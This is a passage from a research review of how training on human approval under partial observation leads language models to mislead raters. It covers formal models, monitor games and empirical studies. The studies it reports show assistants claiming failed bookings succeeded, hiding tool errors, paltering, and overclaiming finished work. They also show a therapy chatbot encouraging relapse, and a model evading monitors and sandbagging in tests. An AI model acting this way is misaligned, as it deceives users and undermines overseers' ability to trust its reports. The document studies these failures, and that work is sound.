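When $p_D=0.9$, the system that stops meets the formal definitions of both failures. The rater overrates its work by 4.5, which is deceptive inflation. It also counts as overjustification, because the rater underrates the default installation by 0.25 on average but never underrates the system that stops, and stopping lowers the true return. The system that stops justifies nothing, so the definition of overjustification covers more than the PhD student's mistake.

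### Why the assistance game gives a different answer

Emmons and colleagues show that RLHF can be modeled as a POAG. The human's only action is to choose one run from each pair she sees, and the assistant has to infer θ from her choices. In their logging example, the optimal policy pair turns logging on and so reveals failures, whereas RLHF leads the assistant to hide them in the first installation task.

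In the installation task with $p=0.5$, logging errors gives a true return $(1-p)r$ higher than discarding them, so a pair of players that maximised true return would log them there too. The difference in behaviour between the two examples therefore isn't explained by the fact that the human in the logging example can use a log to decide whether to run an experiment, while a rater can only vote.

The cause is the rater's belief, which stays the same whatever the system does. Lang and colleagues prove in an appendix that the gap between apparent and true return disappears if she knows the policy that produced each run and reasons perfectly about it. Her average valuation of a policy is then

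$$\sum_{\vec o}P^\pi(\vec o)\sum_{\vec s}P^\pi(\vec s\mid\vec o)\,G(\vec s)=\sum_{\vec s}P^\pi(\vec s)\,G(\vec s)=J(\pi).$$

A rater who knows the system's policy may misjudge single runs, but her errors cancel out over all its runs. If she knows that a system always discards errors, she knows that a log with no mention of CUDA hides a failure. Her $p_H$ is then 1, so the apparent and true returns in the table are equal, and she prefers the system that logs errors. Emmons and colleagues use the same argument from calibrated beliefs for interference. Lang and colleagues call its assumptions unrealistic for RLHF.

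She can still misjudge the system if she only knows how it behaved until recently. In the NumPy task, if the system has always used the default installation, a log that doesn't mention NumPy means success, and $p_D=1$ is the correct belief. But with that belief, stopping after Python looks worth 5 to her and the default installation looks worth 2. Training would therefore teach the system to stop after Python, exploiting the trust that its earlier behaviour earned.

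Letting her learn the system's current policy after each round of training helps in some cases but not in others. In the CUDA task with $p=0.1$ and $r=1$, suppose the system starts by stopping after the drivers and she knows this, so $p_H=0$. Discarding errors then looks worth 2 to her and stopping looks worth 1, so training produces a system that discards errors. Once she finds out, $p_H=1$, and the policy that looks best to her is to attempt the installation and log errors. The system then never produces a log that doesn't mention CUDA, so nothing corrects her suspicion of such logs. It keeps attempting hopeless installations, worth −2.5 each, when stopping would be worth 1. With $p=0.5$, the same process ends with the right policy.

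A second part of the cause is that the learning program takes the rater's votes at face value. Lang and colleagues give a case in which no pattern of votes, honest or strategic, could help. To illustrate with numbers, suppose option *a* is worth 0, *b* is worth 1 and *c* is worth 3, but choosing *c* leads to *a* one time in ten. The results of *b* and *c* look the same to the rater. If her votes favour that shared appearance, the program prefers *b*, which produces it every time. If they favour the appearance of *a*, it prefers *a*. It never settles on *c*, even though choosing *c* is worth 2.7 on average. In a POAG, the two players could agree that a vote for the shared appearance means "take *c*". An optimal pair therefore needs a human who anticipates how the assistant will use her votes and an assistant that interprets them accordingly, and ordinary RLHF has neither.

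The two frameworks also treat hiding differently. Lang and colleagues let observations depend only on the state of the world, not directly on the system's actions, so they represent a hidden failure as a separate state that looks the same as one in which the system has stopped. They deliberately leave out systems that report on their own work, such as an asset manager that assures its client of gains that don't exist. Because a hidden failure has its own penalty $r$, discarding errors does not count as interference under Emmons and colleagues' definition.

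### What the feedback leaves open even when beliefs are known

If the trouble is that the learning program misunderstands what the raters saw, a natural remedy is to tell it. Suppose it knows exactly what belief $B$ the rater forms from each log. It can then look for a return function that, combined with those beliefs, would produce her actual votes. Lang and colleagues prove in their Theorem 5.2 that a return function $\tilde G$ fits the votes exactly when

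$$\tilde G=G+G'+c,$$

where $c$ is a constant and $G'$ meets two conditions. It must average to zero under the belief that each possible log produces, so that it never shows up in a vote. It must also be a sum of rewards for single states, as every return is in this model. They call the set of all such $G'$ the *ambiguity*. If the only member is zero, the votes determine the return as fully as in the case where raters see everything.

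In the NumPy task the ambiguity is zero, and the return can be worked out by subtraction. The rater sees some runs fail before Python is installed and others stop at once, and comparing them shows that a failure is worth −1. She also sees runs in which Python installs and NumPy then visibly fails. Subtracting the −1 from her valuation of those runs gives the value of having Python alone. Her valuation of the ambiguous log is $5p_D$ higher than that, so dividing the difference by the known $p_D$ gives 5 for a silent success.

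The CUDA task has no such route. The log of a successful installation is the same whether or not the system would have discarded errors, so the rater's votes determine only an average of the values of success with logging and success without it. If she thinks both equally likely, her votes fit values of 10 for each, but also 0 with logging and 20 without. A program that inferred the second pair would learn to discard errors.

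The log without CUDA is ambiguous in the same way. In the CUDA task, the apparent return can itself be written as a sum of rewards for single states, so the mistake that the correction is meant to fix fits the votes perfectly, even when the rater's beliefs are modelled correctly. In the NumPy task, the apparent return can't be written that way unless $p_D=0$, because having Python would need to be worth more when the system then stops than when it then fails. The correction works in the NumPy task because it assumes that human values add up state by state. If that assumption is wrong, the subtraction may give a wrong answer.

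Correctly modelling what people see can also make matters worse. Lang and colleagues construct a case in which some return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies than ordinary RLHF does.

### How exact the beliefs have to be

Nobody will know a rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if the ambiguity is zero, small errors in the assumed beliefs lead to small errors in the inferred return. If the assumed belief table is off by at most a small ρ, the error in the return is at most ρ times the size of the return times a constant that depends on the true beliefs. They use this to bound how much true return the resulting policy can lose.

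The constant can be large, as the NumPy task shows. Suppose the rater's true $p_D$ is 0.1 and the program assumes 0.15. It divides 0.5 by 0.15 and infers that a silent success is worth 3.3. A success with a long report is worth 4, so the program keeps producing long reports. If the true value is 0.9 and the program assumes 0.95, it infers 4.7 and correctly chooses the default installation. The same error of 0.05 matters much more when the rater has little faith in silent successes, because her votes then carry little information about them.

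Lang and colleagues tested the correction on both tasks with a simulated rater and $r=1$. They gave the program the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of runs, fitted a reward for each state, and computed the best policy for those rewards.

| Task | Ordinary RLHF | With beliefs modelled | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUDA, $p=0.5$, $p_H=0.5$ | Discards errors | Discards errors | Logs errors |
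| CUDA, $p=0.1$, $p_H=0.9$ | Logs errors | Stops | Stops |
| NumPy, $p=0.5$, $p_D=0.9$ | Stops | Default installation | Default installation |
| NumPy, $p=0.5$, $p_D=0.1$ | Long report | Default installation | Default installation |

The corrected method finds the best policy in three of the four cases, while ordinary RLHF finds it in none. Lang and colleagues attribute the success in the second row to luck, because the votes leave the return ambiguous there too. That leaves only the two NumPy cases as evidence for the method. Both had a handful of states and no noise in the votes, and the program had an exact model of the rater's beliefs.

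The experiments also varied $r$ and the rater's beliefs under ordinary RLHF. In the CUDA task, the trained policy switched exactly where the formula predicts. In the NumPy task, the policy wrote long reports in four settings where the formula predicted it would stop, probably because the fitted model gave each state a fixed reward, which can't reproduce the apparent return in that task.

### Modelling beliefs about features

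No one could build a table of a rater's beliefs over whole runs for a real system, because a person who reads a log doesn't assign probabilities to every possible sequence of machine states, as Lang and colleagues acknowledge. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) therefore replace beliefs over runs with beliefs about features. A feature is something a person cares about in a run, such as whether a robot hand grasped a ball. Each run has a true strength $\lambda(\xi)$ for every feature, and each observation leads the rater to believe that the features have strengths $\epsilon(o)$. Both the true value of a run and her rating of an observation are sums of feature strengths, weighted by how much she likes each feature.

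In an early RLHF experiment, raters watched video of a robot hand and sometimes thought it had grasped a ball when the hand was only in front of the ball. Ordinary RLHF attributes their approval to the hand's position. A program with an accurate model of the raters' beliefs could attribute it to grasping instead, and then reward real grasps.

Lang and Forré prove that ratings determine the return if the true feature strengths of every possible run are a linear combination of the strengths that the rater believes in after some observations. They call such a belief model *complete*. In the NumPy task, let the features be "NumPy installed", "long report" and "failure". When the log doesn't mention NumPy, she believes the strengths are $(p_D,0,0)$. A silent success really has strengths $(1,0,0)$, which is the same list divided by $p_D$, so her votes determine its value. If $p_D=0$, she gives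 silent success no credit, and its value to her can't be recovered from her votes. In the CUDA task, success with logging and success without logging are two features, but she always believes in them in the same proportion, so no combination of her beliefs separates them. The earlier model of Lang and colleagues is a special case in which each feature is a single step from one state to the next.

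The approach works only if a person's beliefs are easier to know than her values. Lang and Forré point out that some belief model always fits, for example one with the single feature "goodness", but knowing that model already requires knowing the values it is supposed to help infer. They also show that a program can use an inexact model if it is complete and *covers* the true one, meaning that it can represent every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. As a preliminary proposal, they suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models.

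Beliefs about what a system will do later can also distort feedback. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) describes a rater who prefers one of two partial paths because she assumes the trained agent will behave optimally. If the agent then makes mistakes, the path she chose can end in catastrophe. In the paper's human study, priming participants to hold different beliefs about the agent's abilities produced a statistically significant change in their preferences. Lang and colleagues assume one fixed belief for each observation, but this result suggests that real raters' beliefs can also depend on what they have been told about the system.

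### Giving someone the full record

Another response is to give raters more information. Lang and colleagues mention combining a few expensive ratings based on full observation with many cheap ones based on partial observation, and letting raters question the system about what it did. Questioning the system requires a reliable way to get truthful answers from it, which nobody has yet.

Li and colleagues argue that belief models don't transfer to open-ended tasks because someone has to specify the possible beliefs by hand. They propose a game between the system and a monitor that reads the complete record of the run. The monitor writes a critique, and a verifier scores it $+c$ for exposing real deception, 0 for correctly reporting none, and $-c$ for a false accusation or missed deception. The system's payoff is its rating minus λ times the monitor's score, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

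With a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is provably free of deception if the expected penalty for each deceptive policy is larger than its gain in rating error over the best honest policy. With an imperfect verifier, the monitor stays accurate if the verifier's expected score is always off by less than $c/2$, and the penalties must be large enough to allow for the verifier's errors. In the CUDA task with $p=0.5$, $r=1$ and $p_H=0.5$, a system that discards errors hides a failure half the time, and its gain in rating error is 1.5. The theorem therefore requires $\lambda c>3$. Discarding errors looks only 1 point better than logging them, so $\lambda c>2$ would be enough to deter it.

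The monitor penalizes only deception, so it does not prevent overjustification. If a system attempts a hopeless installation and logs every error, it deceives nobody and the monitor has nothing to report, but the suspicious rater still prefers it to a system that sensibly stops. The method also needs a monitor that sees and understands everything the system did. Li and colleagues report good results with small language models, including cases where a weaker model monitors a stronger one. But if the record is incomplete or the system can alter it, the monitor has the same problem as the rater.

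## Evidence from language models trained on human approval

Lang and colleagues tested their theory on simulated tasks with only a few states. Since 2024, several groups have trained language models on human approval, or on a proxy for it, and compared raters' judgments of the results with the truth.

### Approval rises while correctness stands still

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, a model chooses between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens (word pieces) and argues for its choice. In the programming task, it writes a Python program, which counts as correct if it passes all the benchmark's tests, an average of 34 per problem.

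Researchers trained models with seven billion parameters and paid people to judge outputs from before and after training on 250 questions per task. In the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per answer. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run it on their own inputs. The judges earned more for correct verdicts and did not know which model had produced each output.

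| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong outputs they approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward learned from verdicts on similar arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, reward learned from public votes on chatbots | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

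Correctness barely rose in any of the three. In the first row, people were wrong more than half the time after reading the trained model's arguments.

The readers had the whole passage on screen but not enough time to read it, which takes about 15 minutes at an ordinary pace. The students could not see how a program behaved on inputs they didn't try. In a pilot they had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests. After training, some of the model's wrong programs passed every test the students wrote, whereas before training its wrong programs typically failed the first one. Its wrong programs also became harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more branching.

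This matches deceptive inflation but not overjustification, since correctness did not fall. The closest case to overjustification that Wen and colleagues mention is a 2023 experiment by Singhal and colleagues, in which a model trained on upvotes wrote longer answers of lower quality. That would be overjustification only if raters had undervalued the shorter answers.

### A judge that never saw the story

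The reading results have a serious flaw. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that training cut each story off after 482 tokens, less than a tenth of the average length. They estimate that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model, which stood in for human judges during training, received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the story.

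Under those conditions, no policy could do much better than chance, so approval could rise only through persuasion. In the critics' rerun, the trained models chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

The critics then repeated the experiment with public votes. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, switched to a newer model that could process the full text, and let the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they shortened the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. However, the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy, so the choice of model or the reasoning step must also have mattered.

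According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team replied that they limited the judge's information by design, since people who evaluate models often have limited information too. The original paper doesn't mention the restriction. Chandna and colleagues reran one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study, so the finding that people approved more wrong answers from the trained models still stands. It is unclear whether ordinary training would have produced such models. The programming result is less open to this doubt, but about a third of the problem descriptions were also cut short, and a limit of 384 tokens on each program may have encouraged dense code.

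The critics agree that the incentive exists and write that it has already led production systems to mislead people, though those systems were trained on feedback from users rather than paid raters.

### Claims that a shopper cannot check

Lang and colleagues left out systems that describe their own work or products to the rater. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied that case with a simulated shopping assistant. The shopper has a requirement, such as 8K resolution, and either buys one of three products or buys nothing. Only the assistant sees a table of eight features for each product, so the shopper relies on what the assistant says.

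A larger language model played the shopper and compared pairs of conversations, and the assistant was trained on about 10,000 of these comparisons. Buying a product that meets the shopper's requirement is worth up to 1, and less if she pays more than necessary. Buying one that doesn't is worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. As training on immediate reactions went on, the shopper's satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of her choices fell below zero, which is worse than buying nothing. This is a particularly clear case of deceptive inflation.

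In a follow-up with the same trained models, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, changed only what the assistant knew about the requested feature of the cheapest product. They made 1,200 scenarios of each kind and recorded whether the assistant claimed the feature was there. For the model Llama-3-8B, the percentages were:

| The assistant's information | Before: yes | Before: unsure | Before: no | After: yes | After: unsure | After: no |
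|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product has the feature | 87.5 | 8.8 | 3.7 | 97.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| Feature not stated | 20.9 | 62.3 | 16.8 | 84.5 | 9.7 | 5.8 |
| Product lacks it | 11.8 | 26.3 | 61.9 | 67.9 | 6.3 | 25.8 |

With the three kinds of scenario equally common, a "yes" was right 73% of the time before training and 39% afterwards. Guessing would be right 33% of the time.

In Blackwell's terms, the new answers are almost exactly a garbling of the old ones. We can reproduce every figure on the right of the table to within two points by keeping all of the untrained model's "yes" answers, changing 85% of its "unsure" answers to "yes", and changing 53% of its "no" answers to "yes" and 4% to "unsure". Apart from that small discrepancy, the new assistant therefore can't serve a shopper better than the old one in any decision.

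The training mainly weakened the link between the model's beliefs and its claims, rather than its ability to work things out. Liang and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions about each feature and measured its belief by the probability it assigned to an answer. They then computed one minus the strength of the correlation between that belief and what the assistant told the shopper, so 0 means that claims follow beliefs closely and 1 means that they are unrelated. Training raised this value by 0.285.

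Some of the misleading replies used only true statements, which is called *paltering*. An example is praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. Before training, paltering was associated with a 0.49 drop in the value of the shopper's choice, with other misleading features held equal. After training, the drop was 0.89, and paltering had overtaken unsupported claims as the most harmful feature. These figures depend on a language model's labels, which agreed with the majority of human labellers 70–90% of the time, although the labellers often disagreed with each other.

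### Failures outside the user's view

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment closest to the installation task of Lang and colleagues. An assistant tries to book a ticket with a tool that returns an error. The simulated user can't see the tool, gives the conversation a thumbs up or down, and tends to react badly to news of an error.

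The model had already had safety training, but harmful behaviour appeared after only a few rounds of training on user feedback. When a booking failed, the assistant told some users that it had gone through, which is a clear case of deceptive inflation. With others, it acted as if it had never tried the booking tool, for example by asking for more details, or it cast doubt on the trip. Casting doubt hides the failure without a false statement about the booking.

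In another of their tests, simulated users tell a chatbot acting as a therapist about a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs. The failure arises because some users reward encouragement, not because anything is hidden, since each user reads the whole reply. When only 2% of users rewarded encouragement, the trained model encouraged those users and gave the rest suitable advice. The conversation contained clues about the user's character, so the model could please the 2% without lowering its ratings from the others. Neither of the two failures in the theory fits this case, because the theory judges the assistant by the rater's own values, and here her rating goes against her interests.

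Williams and colleagues note that a system usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge it, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. The users in their experiments were all language models. They chose not to expose real people to such an assistant, partly for ethical reasons.

Later work has counted how often released agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools, misreport their work. These counts don't show whether training on human approval caused the misreporting.

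- In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59–96% of the incomplete runs were misleading, because the agent either claimed a full review or did not mention the gap.
- *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) covers 9,876 runs of customer-service tasks by eight model families. In the areas where only the agent could act, 44–52% of failures were cases in which it claimed success.
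- *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) examines tasks in which something blocks the agent, such as a download that fails. Most agents usually concealed the failed download, and some invented an answer based on the missing file. On one task the paper's measure of deception ran from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2.
- *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts users' own reports of failures. In 679 of them, or 10.3%, the agent misstated what it had done. One user found that an agent had left one of 15 files without a working update, although it had reported otherwise.

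The last figure is a share of complaints, not of tasks. The other figures come from tests that give agents difficult or impossible work, so they probably overstate how often an ordinary user receives a false report.

Developers have begun to estimate how often models misbehave in conditions closer to ordinary use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, in which the model received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The flags cover serious misbehaviour in general, so they don't measure how often the model concealed failures. OpenAI also committed in advance to forecasts of how often an earlier model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, would show 20 unwanted behaviours in real use, including lying about tools.

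### What changes when the rater sees more

If the problem comes from what the rater can't see, showing her more should reduce it. *RLHS* (reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation) tests this most directly. In ordinary training, the shopper rates the conversation right away, so she has to predict how the purchase will turn out, and the assistant can make her prediction more favorable by exaggerating. In hindsight simulation, a language model simulates the purchase and its result before the shopper gives her rating.

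The model that simulates the result doesn't see the conversation, so any errors it makes don't depend on what the assistant claimed, and the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating. In the simulated shop, training with hindsight raised both satisfaction and true value.

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two assistants. Each person received a requirement, questioned the assistant, decided whether to buy, and rated the conversation. Buyers then learned whether the product met the requirement, rated the assistant again, and chose whether to keep the product.

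| Assistant trained on | First rating (of 5) | Rating after the outcome | True value | Buyers who regretted it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback after a simulated outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings hardly differ, so a developer who collected only those would have no reason to prefer the second assistant. This study is also the strongest evidence on a remedy, because real people made the choices. But they shopped to meet assigned requirements in ten scenarios, and the assistant's replies were written in advance.

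Hindsight helps only with consequences that somebody observes or simulates. Participants who didn't buy anything got no further information. If training works the same way, an assistant that talks a shopper out of a good product is never corrected. Similarly, a log that doesn't mention CUDA can't show what would have happened.

The other evidence on fuller observation is more confounded by other changes. Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness, which amounts to having a rater who sees everything. Correctness rose, and people approved wrong outputs much less often than after ordinary approval training, though still somewhat more often than before training. On the reading task, these models' explanations were often unconvincing and left people unsure. People therefore probably undervalued some right answers, and training on their approval would have rewarded effort spent on persuasion.

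In the critics' rerun of the reading task, the judge and the model regained access to the story at the same time, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the better-informed judge. In the customer-service tests, claims of success made up only 3% of failures in the one area where a simulated user could check the state of the system, compared with 44–52% in other areas. But the areas differ in other ways, and nobody retrained a model to make the comparison.

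### Filters, detectors and full records

Adding a second judge is less reliable. Williams and colleagues used another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking task, this stopped the assistant from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded. The assistant then learned to steer users away from booking, for example with remarks about the weather in New York, which the filter was less likely to catch. The incentive to hide errors remained because users still disliked hearing about them.

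The researchers also mixed ordinary safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in the therapy conversations, but it improved the model's scores on public tests for flattery and toxic language. Those tests had barely detected the harm even without the added safety examples, and had not detected it at all when 2% of users were susceptible.

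Detectors that read a model's internal activity have not solved the problem either. One method scored 99.3% at detecting deliberately planted bad behaviour, where 50% is chance, but did little better than chance on the programs from Wen and colleagues. This may be because a model trained to misbehave on a cue has an internal pattern that a model trained only for approval lacks.

Researchers have also proposed tools that help a person check an output, such as automatic test cases, written critiques, and debates between models. Wen and colleagues point out that most of this work has not measured whether the tools help people catch misleading errors, as opposed to ordinary ones. In their programming task, the students could already run tests, but the trained model's programs could pass the tests they chose.

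A complete record of an agent's actions is useful only if the reader looks for the right things. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* found that language models acting as judges treated long, complicated sequences of actions as evidence of success. In tasks on personal apps, agents often read data without changing anything and then claimed to have finished. A detector that used the sequence of calls to the apps scored 0.95 on new tasks, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

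OpenAI now monitors complete runs of its most capable models inside the company, including the written reasoning that precedes an answer. But the Astra system card reports that Astra has more control over this reasoning than its predecessor did and is less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When instructed to evade the monitors in tests, Astra could underperform on purpose and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that it hides messages in innocent-looking text, and says that it breaks safety restrictions less often overall. Still, a record that the model partly writes itself is a weaker check than a record of what its tools did.

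### Nobody in these studies tested helpful interference

None of these experiments tests whether an assistant that shares a person's goals can serve her better by hiding information. Support for that claim still comes from the proofs by Emmons and colleagues and their simulated product choice, in which a formula represents the person.

The shopping experiments could not easily have shown interference that helps the human. The assistant can freely tell the shopper anything and she can state her requirement, so neither of the first two reasons for interference applies. The third reason, that a person chooses more reliably with less detail, might justify leaving out how much better one product is, but not claiming a feature that the product lacks.

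The booking and therapy experiments are relevant to how anyone could recognise helpful interference. Williams and colleagues let the therapy chatbot write out its reasoning before replying. In that reasoning, the chatbot almost always justified harmful replies as good for the user, and it often expressed a willingness to deceive her for her own benefit. This reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its reply, so a system that says it hides information for the user's benefit may have learned to hide it because users rewarded it for doing so.

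Testing whether interference helps people would require a measure of benefit that doesn't depend on their approval. The human study by Liang and colleagues has such a measure, because it scores what the shopper ends up with separately from how she rates the conversation. Researchers could give one group an assistant that removes unsuitable products and another group an assistant that shows every product and marks the unsuitable ones. If the first group made better choices, and still thought so after seeing what the assistant had removed, that would be evidence that hiding the products had helped them.
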